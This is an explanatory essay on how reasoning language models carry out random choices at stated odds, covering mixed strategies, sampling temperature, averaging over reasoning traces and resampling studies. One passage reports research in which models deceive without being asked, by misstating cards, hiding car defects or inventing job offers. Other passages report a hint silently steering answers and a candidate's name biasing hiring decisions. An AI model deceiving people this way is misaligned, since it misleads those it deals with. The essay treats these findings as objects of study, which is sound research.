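# Sampled reasoning and intended probabilities in language model choices

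## How a reasoning model comes to make a random choice

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people have begun to use them to make decisions as well as answer questions. Some decisions call for randomness at fixed odds. A tax authority audits at random because taxpayers who could predict the audits would cheat around them, and a shop varies its sales so that rivals cannot predict its prices. A model given such a task may be told the right odds or work them out itself. Unless it also has a random number generator, its only source of randomness is the process that generates its text. It may therefore understand the odds and still fail to choose at those odds.

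### Why an agent would want to mix

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan to choose among options at random, with fixed probabilities. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each pick heads or tails and reveal their picks at the same moment. Player 1 wins a coin from Player 2 if the picks match and loses one to Player 2 if they differ.

Suppose Player 1 plays heads with probability p, and Player 2 has learned p from watching. Player 2 then wins an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 coins a round by always playing tails, and 1 − 2p by always playing heads. One of these is positive unless p is one half, so Player 2 can profit from any other value of p. By the same argument, Player 2 must also play heads half the time to keep Player 1 from profiting. When both play 50–50, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

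In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) had a small model, Mistral v0.3, play matching pennies 1,000 times, and it picked heads 77.9 per cent of the time. An opponent who knew this and always played tails would win an average of about 0.56 of a coin per round. The model could correctly state the 50–50 equilibrium, but when told to play it, the model picked heads even more often, 81.6 per cent of the time. Far stronger models have since replaced Mistral v0.3, but the gap between stating a mixed strategy and playing it remains.

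The right odds are not always even. Silva also describes a version in which matching on heads pays Player 1 seven coins instead of one. Player 2 must now play heads only one time in five, because Player 2's mix has to make heads and tails equally good for Player 1. If Player 2 plays heads with probability q, heads earns Player 1 an average of 7q − (1 − q) and tails earns (1 − q) − q, and the two are equal at q = 1/5. Player 1 still plays heads half the time, even though only Player 1's prize changed.

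In a security example from *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a patrol agent that inspects one of four servers per request, and the prompt said that each server should have an equal chance. An attacker who has watched the patrol will target the server it inspects least, so the attack succeeds with probability one minus the smallest inspection rate. If the patrol inspects all four equally often, that probability is 75 per cent. Three of Google's Gemini models chose so unevenly over 1,024 separate runs that the attacker would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time.

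Mixing can also be useful without an opponent. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, use a problem from gene sequencing: a fragment fits two near-identical genes equally well, and 1,000 earlier fragments have been assigned to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. For the totals to reflect the true activity of the two genes, the model should assign such fragments to A 40 per cent of the time. Assigning them all to B, the likelier gene, looks reasonable case by case but distorts the totals.

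In all these cases an agent must find the right mix and then carry it out, and it can fail at either step. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, isolates the second step with a prompt that has no opponent and no prizes, only an instruction to pick one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. A prompt of that kind, "Choose A with probability 0.3, otherwise B," makes a good running example. It is easy to understand, and the difficulty is entirely in carrying it out. To see that difficulty, one has to look at how the model produces its answer.

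### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's family of models. To produce the next token, the model's network processes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate step, the sampler, draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The network then processes the longer text, and the cycle repeats. Nearly all the randomness in a model's output comes from these draws.

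A setting called temperature adjusts the token probabilities. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales them to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures concentrate the draws on the most likely tokens, and higher ones spread them out. At zero the sampler always takes the most likely token, although Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs.

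If a model gives A a probability of exactly 0.3 and B exactly 0.7 when it answers, the sampler will pick A 30 per cent of the time at T = 1. That falls to about 15 per cent at T = 0.5 and about 3 per cent at T = 0.25, and rises to about 40 per cent at T = 2. So even a model with exactly the right probabilities follows the instruction only at T = 1. Users cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets it to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

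A further problem, as Gu, De and colleagues point out, is that the sampler draws tokens while an agent chooses actions, and the two seldom correspond one to one. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the draw that separates them comes one token later. This doesn't arise in the running example, because A and B are single tokens.

### What reasoning adds

When a model answers the 0.3 prompt immediately, a single token draw makes the choice. To follow the instruction, the network must put probability 0.3 on A at that position, which is also the only place to check whether it did. Models often fail even at this. For a 0.7/0.3 target, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a gap between the two options so wide that, at T = 1, the less likely one would come up less than once in a million draws.

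A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before it answers. It samples the trace token by token until it produces a special token that marks the end of thinking, then samples the answer in the same way, with both the prompt and the trace as context (*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, 2026). The probability of a given trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

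That product gets small quickly. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) studied sixteen models on school-level mathematics and science questions, and in the most accurate pairings of model and task the reasoning ran to about 240 tokens. If the sampler had a 90% chance of picking the most likely token at every step, the chance of a 240-token trace made up entirely of those tokens would be about one in a hundred billion. Two runs on the same prompt will therefore almost never produce the same reasoning, although they may well reach the same conclusion in different words. Frontier models can write far more than this. For Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort settings, Anthropic advises starting with an allowance of 64,000 tokens for thinking and answer together.

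Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that studying one reasoning trace is not enough to understand a reasoning model. A model that answers without reasoning performs one deterministic computation, which an investigator can follow from input to output. A reasoning model defines a distribution over many possible traces, and any single trace is one sample from it.

If a model chooses between A and B while reasoning, the user also often cannot see that step directly. Claude Opus 5 reasons by default but returns an empty reasoning field unless a summary is requested, and the three commercial models in Foster's experiments likewise provided summaries instead of full traces.

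### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

With a trace in the picture, "the probability of A" can mean three things.

The intended probability is the chance that the instruction specifies or that the model works out, as with the 40 per cent in the sequencing problem. In the running case it is 0.3, whatever the model then does.

The probability given the trace is the probability the model assigns to A at the answer token, after a particular stretch of reasoning. If the trace ends "so I will go with B", this number will be close to zero, even if the model might have picked A after a different sampled trace. Gu, De and colleagues avoided this measurement because the models they tested produce long traces and may already have settled on an option by the end of them. Probabilities measured after the trace depend on that earlier reasoning and leave out the randomness in how it was sampled.

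The overall frequency is how often A comes up across many fresh calls with the same prompt. Each fresh call starts from the prompt alone, so it draws a new trace and then a new answer. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) defines the exact quantity this frequency estimates as the total probability of all the responses the model could write that state A. This total is the probability of answering A averaged over traces, and it is the probability that an opponent or user faces.

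Four imaginary models show how the numbers can part company. All of them receive the 0.3 prompt, and all run at T = 1.

| Imaginary model | Intended probability of A | Probability of A given the trace | Overall frequency of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once, with the right odds on the answer token | 0.3 | 0.3 (the trace is empty) | 0.3 |
| Reasons, and leaves the odds open until the answer token | 0.3 | 0.3 after every trace | 0.3 |
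| Reasons, and argues itself into A in three traces out of ten | 0.3 | Near 1 after some traces, near 0 after the rest | 0.3 |
| Reasons, and always argues itself into B | 0.3 | Near 0 after every trace | Near 0 |

Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the first three models apart. They differ in where randomness enters the process, which matters when fixing a model that gets the frequency wrong. Adjusting the probabilities at the answer token has no effect if the model's reasoning has already determined the answer.

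*D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) also separates a target probability, a token probability and a resulting frequency, but it counts the frequency within one long list of numbers that the model writes in a single reply. Frequencies from such a list and from fresh calls do not measure the same thing, because each entry in the list can depend on the entries before it, which is impossible across fresh calls.

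A reasoned answer involves hundreds of draws, and the last one could implement the 0.3 if the reasoning leaves the choice open. An earlier draw could implement it instead, for example when the model writes down the result of an imagined die roll. The choice might also build up from many small draws that tilt the argument one way or the other, in which case the overall probability need not be 0.3. Or the draws might not affect the choice at all, and the model would answer B every time.

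### What it takes to check

A single answer cannot show whether a model followed the intended mix because, as Arabi and colleagues note, any outcome with a positive target probability is a valid draw. If the mix is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, a model that always returns B gives the answer a perfect randomizer would give seven times in ten. The model's reasoning may raise suspicions, but it too is only one sample.

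Many fresh calls can show whether a model chooses with the intended probability. Large errors show up quickly. A model that picks A 30 per cent of the time would pick B nine times in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, so nine straight Bs are reason to doubt that it does. Confirming that a model is close to 30 per cent takes many more calls. Foster puts the usual 95 per cent margin of error, for a probability of one half, at about nine percentage points with 120 decisions and 4.5 points with 480. The margins at 0.3 are only a little narrower, so 120 calls will not reliably distinguish a model that picks A 30 per cent of the time from one that picks it 25 per cent of the time.

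The calls also have to use the same prompt. Experimenters usually vary which option comes first, because models favour certain positions, and then pool the results. One of Foster's games was a version of matching pennies in which the correct mix was 50–50. In all 1,440 of its replies as one of the two players, Google's Gemma 4 reasoned and then chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Half the prompts listed one action first and half the other, so the pooled share was exactly one half, even though the model's choice never varied for a given order.

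## The overall frequency as an average over reasoning traces

When a user sends the prompt "Choose A with probability 0.3, otherwise B", the model returns a single letter, which it could have reached through an enormous number of reasoning traces. The overall frequency of A is the total probability of the traces that end in A. Writing out this sum shows how the frequency can differ from the intended 0.3.

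### Adding up the traces

In one call the model writes a trace, r, and then an answer. The probability that it writes this particular trace and then answers A is the probability of the trace times the probability of A given the trace. Each call produces exactly one trace, so the different ways of arriving at A never overlap, and their probabilities add:

P(A | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(A | prompt, r)

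The sum runs over every trace the model could write, so the overall frequency is an average of the probabilities given each trace, weighted by how likely the model is to write that trace. Arabi and colleagues start from the same sum, taken over whole responses, and keep a separate category for responses that state no valid option. The examples below leave such responses out, so the probabilities of A and B add up to 1.

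The formula does not include the intended probability. The 0.3 in the prompt affects the overall frequency only through the two factors: which traces the model tends to write, and how it answers after each of them. No step compares the overall frequency with 0.3 and corrects it. If the user changes 0.3 to 0.2, the overall frequency may fall by 0.1, change by some other amount, or stay the same.

The overall frequency can stay the same when the stated probability changes. When Foster had Gemma 4 reason before each answer, it never chose the named letter in 480 replies at a stated probability of 1/100, and it also never chose it at 1/10, 1/4 or 1/3. It always chose the letter at 2/3 and above, so its behavior switched from never to always around one half.

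Without a trace, the sum has only one term, and anyone who can read the token probabilities can compute it exactly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) does this for 18 lines of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) picking a number from a range. It adds up the probabilities of every way of spelling each number, so the result contains no sampling error. Nobody can do the same over all possible traces, even short ones, so a reasoning model's average has to be estimated from fresh calls.

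### Splitting the variance

Two models with the same overall frequency can differ in where the randomness enters, and we can measure this using variance. If we score a call 1 when the answer is A and 0 when it is B, the variance of the score is P(1 − P), where P is the overall frequency of A. This variance is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and largest for one that picks each letter half the time.

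Now write pᵣ for the probability of A given trace r, and E for an average over traces. The law of total variance gives

P(1 − P) = E[pᵣ(1 − pᵣ)] + Var(pᵣ)

The average of pᵣ is P, so the first part equals P − E[pᵣ²], the second equals E[pᵣ²] − P², and they add up to P − P². *MMR1* (Leng, Wang et al., 2025) applies this identity to whether a reasoning model's answer is correct, but it holds for any outcome with two values, including a choice between A and B.

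E[pᵣ(1 − pᵣ)] is the average variance that comes from sampling the answer token after a trace. Var(pᵣ) is the variance between traces, which is fixed by the time the model finishes reasoning. The first term is zero if each trace makes one letter certain, and the second is zero if every trace gives the same odds.

The between-trace share of the total also equals the correlation between two answers sampled after the same trace. If the share is one, the two answers always match, and if it is zero, they match no more often than answers from two fresh calls.

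Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured a share of this kind. They had two models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about uncertain facts, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case they sampled five stretches of reasoning, and after each one they sampled several replies to a request for a numerical probability. Differences between the stretches of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance in the replies. This figure is only weak evidence about a choice between A and B, because the models were stating probabilities and Smolin and Wilder deliberately did not ask them to settle on a number in the reasoning prompt. The same method would work for such a choice, however.

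Some method like it is necessary, because the answers to fresh calls vary by P(1 − P) however the two parts divide it.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to average over possible values of a model's parameters, rather than over reasoning traces. Their average estimates how well the training data determine a prediction. A deployed model's parameters are fixed, but its answers still vary because the sampler draws a new trace each time.

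### A worked example

Suppose a model answering the 0.3 prompt writes three kinds of trace. Most often it argues for B, the more likely letter. Sometimes it imagines rolling a die, and occasionally it argues for A, the less likely letter. The numbers here are invented.

| Kind of trace | Share of traces | Probability of A given the trace | Contribution to the frequency of A | Contribution to the variance left to the answer token |
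|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for B | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.0080 | 0.0079 |
| Imagines a die roll | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.0900 | 0.0360 |
| Argues for A | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.0485 | 0.0015 |
| All traces | 1.00 | | 0.1465 | 0.0454 |

The model picks A 14.65 per cent of the time, less than half the requested rate. The total variance is 0.1465 × 0.8535, or about 0.125. Sampling the answer token accounts for 0.045 of that, and differences between traces account for the remaining 0.080, or about 64 per cent. Two answers sampled after the same trace would match 91 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for answers from two separate calls.

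The die traces are 15 per cent of the total, but they supply three fifths of the As and most of the variance left to the answer token. That variance is an artefact of sorting die traces with different rolls into one group. Once the model has written down a roll, little doubt remains about the answer. Suppose the die has ten sides, the model counts 1 to 3 as A, and it writes one of those numbers in six die traces out of ten, where a fair die would give three. If the answer always follows the roll, the probability of A after each trace is either one or zero, and 0.6 is the average across the die traces.

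Sorting the die traces by the number rolled leaves the overall frequency at 0.1465 but moves their 0.036 of variance from the answer token to the traces, which raises the between-trace share from 64 to about 92.5 per cent. The same could happen with the other two groups, since a probability of 0.01 might also be an average over a few traces that end firmly in A and many that end firmly in B. Finer sorting never lowers the between-trace share, so a share calculated from broad categories is a lower bound.

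### Two faithful ways to choose

A model that follows the 0.3 prompt has a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which can be split in any proportion between the answer token and the traces. If the model gives A a probability of 0.3 at the answer token after every trace, all of the variance comes from sampling that token. If 30 per cent of its traces lead to A with certainty and the rest lead to B with certainty, all of the variance lies between traces. If half the traces give A a probability of 0.6 and the other half give it 0, the overall frequency is still 0.3, with 0.12 of the variance at the answer token and 0.09 between traces.

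It is not in itself an error for the trace to settle the choice, just as it is not an error to flip a coin, look at it and then announce the result. The error in the worked example is that the average probability over its traces is 0.1465, which would be just as wrong if the choice were made entirely by sampling the answer token.

The two faithful models give the same answer frequencies over fresh calls, but they differ once someone reads or reuses a trace. A reader can tell the coming answer from a trace that settles the choice, but not from one that leaves the odds open. If an application saves one trace and samples several answers from it, every answer is the same letter when the trace settles the choice, while each is a new draw at 0.3 when the trace leaves the odds open.

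Even when a trace only partly settles the answer, repeated answers from it give less information about the overall frequency than the same number of fresh calls. In the worked example, 100 answers, ten from each of ten traces, are about as informative as 15 fresh calls.

### What could make the shares come out right

If the random choice happens when the answer token is sampled, the network has to produce one particular probability at one known position, and training can target that. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports two ways to do this, training directly on the right token probabilities and training on many answers drawn from the target distribution. Both substantially improved sampling across 12 models, including on types of distribution left out of training.

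If the random choice is made within the reasoning trace, the 0.3 probability of A has to be the total probability of all the traces that lead to A. There are a vast number of possible traces, and no single token in any of them needs to have probability 0.3. While writing one trace, the network has no access to the traces it would have written in other calls. If small differences in wording influence which option the reasoning favours, there is no reason for exactly three traces in ten to favour A. The exception is a trace in which the model first generates something random, such as a string of characters, and uses it to choose. The model then only has to generate the string with the right probabilities.

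Longer reasoning adds random draws but does not always bring the overall frequency closer to the intended probability. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models for a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability of a 1, and requested between 0 and 500 words of reasoning. They tested 101 probabilities and sampled 100 answers for each. Llama 3.1 improved slightly as the reasoning got longer, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 showed no consistent gain, and their errors sometimes grew. Extra draws can spread the values of pᵣ further apart without moving their average to the intended probability.

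Ordinary training by reward does not push the frequency towards 0.3 either. Suppose a model answers A with overall frequency P and otherwise answers B, earning a reward of a for A and b for B. Its expected reward is Pa + (1 − P)b, which is linear in P. If a and b differ, the best value of P is 0 or 1, and if they are equal, every value of P is equally good. A reward that scores each answer separately therefore never makes 0.3 the single best frequency. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the general point that training for expected reward can leave a model with most of its probability on a single output.

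Evidence on instruction training is consistent with this. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compares models before and after that training on number choices where there is no reason to prefer any option. In all 15 pairs where both versions gave usable answers, the trained version spread its choices less evenly.

A reward can work if it is computed from many answers together. In the method of Arabi and colleagues, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response gets a reward of twice the difference between the target probability of its answer and the share of the other responses that gave that answer. Suppose the target for A is 0.3, and 10 of 64 responses give A while the rest give B. For each A, 9 of the other 63 responses also give A, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 9/63), or about +0.31. Each B gets 2 × (0.7 − 53/63), or about −0.28. Training subtracts the group's average from each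 reward, then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

This adjustment applies to the whole text of a response, so in principle it can change how often a model writes traces that lead to A as well as what it answers after them. The experiments did not really test this, because an answer with extra words around it counted as invalid. The method did improve direct answers. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 per cent of the time, a small Qwen model put a probability of 0.678 on heads before training and 0.041 after it, which is still about eight times the target.

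### Reading the odds after a trace

With an open-weight model, an investigator can read the probability of A at the answer token and may mistake it for the model's mix. In the worked example, that probability would be 0.01, 0.6 or 0.97, depending on which trace was sampled, and never 0.1465 or 0.3. Xiao and colleagues, like Gu, De and colleagues, note the problem and count sampled answers instead.

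The same problem arises in work on questions about images, where the probability of the answer token is an obvious way to estimate how unsure a model is. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that as a trace converges on a conclusion, this probability increasingly measures agreement with the trace, whether or not the conclusion is right. Agreement among ten separately sampled answers remained a good guide to uncertainty. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, found that answer-token uncertainty became useless for spotting errors in a reasoning model from the Qwen family but kept much of its value in one from the GLM family.

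Switching the reasoning off and reading the first token's probabilities does not solve the problem. Gu and colleagues did this with models asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, and OLMo 3, a reasoning model, put 69 per cent of its probability on the digit 3. This describes the model when it answers at once, but in the formula it is the term for an empty trace, which may have almost no weight when the model is free to reason.

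The average of probability readings taken after many fresh traces converges to the overall frequency. It needs fewer traces than counting answers does for the same precision, because it removes the randomness of the final draw. In the worked example, averaging 64 readings would be as precise as counting 100 answers. The saving shrinks as the traces determine more of the choice, and disappears when they determine it completely.

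### What temperature can do

One possible remedy is to adjust the temperature T. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T, which divides the log-odds of a two-way choice by T.

Suppose a trace ends with an argument for B, and the probability of B is then 99.9 per cent. The odds are 999 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 6.91. The probability specified in the prompt is 70 per cent, which means odds of 7 to 3 and a logarithm of 0.85. Lowering B's probability to 70 per cent would therefore require a temperature of 6.91/0.85, or about 8. At T = 2, which is already high, the probability of B would still be 97 per cent.

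No single temperature would suit every trace. A trace that leaves B at 99 per cent needs a temperature of about 5.4 to match the intended probability. A trace that leaves A at 97 per cent would still give A about 60 per cent of the time at T = 8, and no temperature would bring it below one half, because raising the temperature moves every choice towards 50–50, whatever probability the prompt specifies.

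Raising the temperature also makes tokens other than A and B more likely at the answer position. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each one except A and B has a probability of one in a hundred billion at T = 1. Together, these other tokens have a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled. At T = 8, each has about 4 per cent of the weight of B, and there are so many of them that the model would answer with A or B only about once in 3,000 tries.

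In practice, temperature usually applies to the whole response, so it enters the formula twice, changing both which traces the model writes and the odds after each trace. At temperature 0, the model writes nearly the same trace every time, and the overall frequency goes to 0 or 1. At 8, the flattening that lets other tokens swamp the two letters would also affect every token of the reasoning, and the trace would turn to gibberish long before the model reached an answer.

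Experiments have reached the limit at much lower temperatures. Foster raised the temperature for three open-weight models that only had to reply with a single letter. The share of valid replies fell to 83 per cent at 1.25 for Nemotron, to 86 per cent at 1.5 for Qwen3.8 and to 80 per cent at 2 for Gemma 4. At every temperature Foster kept, each model missed at least five of the nine stated probabilities by a statistically significant margin. Gu and colleagues raised it as high as 10 for models asked to sample numbers. The results still failed statistical tests against the target distributions, and the models often did not put their answer in the requested format.

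## Where in the reasoning the choice is settled

A reasoning model given the prompt "Choose A with probability 0.3, otherwise B" may answer A in one call and B in the next. The overall frequency of A averages over such calls, so it cannot show where in the reasoning a particular call's answer was settled. Part of the explanation follows from how the models work, but the rest requires experiments that stop a trace partway and let the model finish it again.

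### What can differ between two calls

Each call starts from the same prompt and the same network parameters, so the network computes the same activations (internal values) and gives the first token the same probabilities. The calls can diverge only when the sampler draws a token. After that, the network processes the prompt plus the tokens drawn so far, and its activations at any point depend only on that text. If one call ends in A and another in B, the sampler must have drawn a different token at some point.

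This rule holds only approximately on real hardware. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the total of many numbers can depend on the order in which a processor adds them. Providers usually process several users' requests together, and the size of that batch can change the order. The token probabilities may then differ in a late decimal place from one call to the next. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one comes out, even at temperature zero. At ordinary temperatures the effect is tiny compared with the sampler's randomness, and the rounding errors are unrelated to the 0.3 in the prompt.

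The model may still lean towards one letter before it writes anything. For example, its activations at the last word of the prompt might already favour B. That leaning is the same in every call, so it can affect the odds of each answer but cannot explain why one call ended in A and another in B.

### Regenerating the rest of a trace

Researchers use resampling to look for the point where a model commits to an answer. They keep a reasoning trace up to the end of sentence i, let the model write the rest many times, and record how often each answer comes up. Repeating this for every i gives a curve for each answer. The curve for answer A starts at A's overall frequency, because keeping no sentences is the same as calling the model again from the start. It ends at the probability of A given the full trace.

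The curve's value after any sentence is an average over everything the model might write next, so the next sentence leaves it unchanged on average. If the curve stands at 0.3 and some next sentences would raise it, others must lower it. It follows that the sum of the squared changes along a trace, averaged over traces, equals the between-trace variance.

A model that answers A in 30 per cent of calls and always settles the choice before the answer token has a between-trace variance of 0.21. It might settle the choice in one decisive sentence, which takes the curve from 0.3 to 1 in three traces out of ten and to 0 in the other seven. The average squared move is then 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. It might instead settle the choice gradually. If each sentence moves the curve up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the average squared move is 0.01 per sentence, and the curve takes 21 sentences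 on average to reach 0 or 1. Resampling could distinguish these two cases, but the answers alone could not.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, so the answer varied between calls. For each problem they took one trace that reached the right answer and one that did not, and regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so a single curve could require about 14,000 continuations.

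One study measured how much a sentence mattered by comparing the answers that followed it with the answers that followed when the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations.

An older test, which takes less compute than resampling, interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations changed the answer most. But a calculation may supply a number the model needs to answer, even if the model would do that calculation in nearly every continuation once it had settled on a plan. Forced answers therefore measure what the model can already answer, while resampling measures which answer the trace is likely to reach.

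The distinction between forcing an answer and resampling the rest of the trace matters a lot for a random choice. For example, a model might discuss the odds for ten sentences and always end such a discussion with "so I will go with B". Forced answers might look undecided until the last sentence, but resampling would give A a probability of zero throughout, because every continuation ends with B.

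### Sudden forks

The decisive step can be much smaller than a sentence. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens that changed the outcome in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They had it write a reasoned answer using the most likely token at every step. At each position, they listed the other tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent and generated 30 continuations for each. This took about a million tokens per answer, so they limited it to 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

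One question was about an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and from that token on almost every continuation ended in Mia Sara. In a physics question, the decisive token was a digit. The model had written an equation that works out to 8.9, the right answer, but when stating the result it gave the digit 9 a probability of 54 per cent and the digit 8 only 29 per cent. It wrote 9.8 and kept that answer. In some cases, the final answer depended on tokens unrelated to the problem. In one arithmetic question, the distribution of final answers depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

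A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 63 per cent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and in 43 per cent of answers to general exam questions. The share was about 30 per cent for two sets of mathematics problems and one of multi-step factual questions, 7 per cent for short stories with a choice of two endings, and zero for a simple task about the final position of a coin. Small risks at each token also add up over an answer. Bigelow and colleagues estimated that answers had, on average, a 13 to 33 per cent chance, depending on the task, of finishing without a token that would have led to a very different spread of outcomes.

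Curves estimated from few continuations look too jagged. With 100 continuations at each point, the standard error is up to five percentage points, so neighbouring points can easily differ by seven points through chance alone. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the movement remains under heavier sampling, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 exam questions. With 20 continuations at a position, real changes were hard to tell from noise. With 1,000, the curves became smooth, with long stretches that stayed flat or drifted slowly and a few sharp steps between them. The error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected from sampling noise. Forks are therefore real, but experiments with few continuations will also show false ones.

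*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) studies decisions that are closer to a mixed strategy, which chooses among acceptable options, than to an exam question with one right answer. In one setting, a model plays cards face down and announces their rank, which it may misstate. In others, it sells a used car with hidden defects, or negotiates a job offer and can invent a better offer. The prompts never asked for deception. Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations in which the same model sometimes deceived and sometimes did not, then drew 50 continuations from selected points in each trace.

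Merrill and Srivastava counted a sentence as a turning point if it changed the deception rate by more than 0.3. Depending on the model, 16 to 58 per cent of traces that ended in deception had a turning point, as did 21 to 71 per cent of traces that ended honestly. On average, the first turning point came 52 to 67 per cent of the way through the trace. When human readers saw a deceptive trace up to just before the turning point, a majority predicted deception in 26 per cent of cases. When the turning point was included, a majority did so in 79 per cent.

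GPT-OSS-20B had the fewest turning points of any model in deceptive traces and the most in honest ones, perhaps because of its starting rate of deception. If a model deceives in 80 per cent of its continuations from the outset, the rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points from there, but it can fall much further in a trace that ends honestly. A trace without a turning point may therefore still have been settled before the end, either because it started close to its conclusion or because it moved there in steps too small to count as turning points.

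### Gradual drift

Macar and colleagues found small steps of this kind. They gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong option. On 40 questions, the hint raised the share of answers that matched it by at least ten percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint and copied its first i sentences into a call whose prompt contained no hint. The model then finished the trace 100 times.

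The more of the trace the researchers copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, although the hint itself was gone. Some rise was unavoidable because they had chosen traces that ended in that answer, but it was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks second thoughts in these traces, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint.

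Their study of job applications found the same process in a decision without a right answer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model read a résumé for a mid-level IT post and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers ran each prompt in an existing collection 100 times and kept the eight whose answers varied, which had an average yes rate of 46.3 per cent. For each résumé, and for each of four versions of the candidate's name, they generated 500 traces, then regenerated the ending once from every sentence. One continuation is too few to estimate a sentence's effect, but similar sentences recur across hundreds of traces, so the researchers sorted them into 32 groups per résumé and averaged the change in the yes rate after each group.

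Remarks that the candidate's previous job was more senior pushed the answer towards no. Remarks about facts irrelevant to the post, such as being bilingual, often did too. Whether a call ended in yes depended partly on which of these remarks the sampler happened to produce.

The model wrote some groups of sentences at different rates for the two résumé versions that differed most, one with a Black woman's name and one with a white man's, and those differences went in the same direction as the difference in how often it answered yes. On average, the presence or absence of these sentences accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect, though the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. If a similar process decides between A and B, the 0.3 in the prompt also affects the choice indirectly, by changing how often the model writes particular kinds of sentences.

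### One model's trace in another model

Resampling shows how the text moves one model towards its answer. Another way to separate the text's effect from the model's is to have a different model read the text. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven reasoning models and every pairing of trace-writer and reader. The models judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The test used items on which people disagree, each labelled by 100 people. The researchers took the reader's probabilities for the options at the answer token, after it had processed the trace, and used them to calculate two measures. These were accuracy, which depends only on the reader's top option, and the distance between the reader's full set of probabilities and the spread of human labels.

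On the MNLI dataset, the source of the trace explained 99.5 per cent of the variance in accuracy across the pairings. It explained only 8.7 per cent of the variance in distance from the human labels, while the reader's identity explained 83.3 per cent. Readers given the same traces had nearly the same accuracy but distributed the remaining probability differently.

The researchers also cut each trace into ten parts and made the reader answer after each part. The table shows how much of the variance in accuracy the trace explained for MNLI, which has three options, and for αNLI, in which the reader picks the better of two explanations.

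| Part of the trace supplied | MNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Five tenths | 4.3% | 41.7% |
| Seven tenths | 18.4% | 67.3% |
| Eight tenths | 38.3% | 76.2% |
| Nine tenths | 65.2% | 83.5% |
| All | 99.5% | 99.4% |

On MNLI, most of the trace's control over accuracy builds up in the last three tenths. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because traces often end by stating a conclusion, which the reader adopts. On αNLI, the two-option task, control builds up earlier.

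These percentages describe differences between pairings of models, not the between-trace share of the variance in one model's choices. They are still relevant to a model that tries to leave the odds open until the answer token. Its trace has to produce a probability of 0.3 at that token, and in these experiments the probabilities beyond the top choice depended mainly on the model reading the trace. However, the tasks asked for a single label, so the traces had little reason to state any odds. A trace that ended with the number 0.3 might work better.

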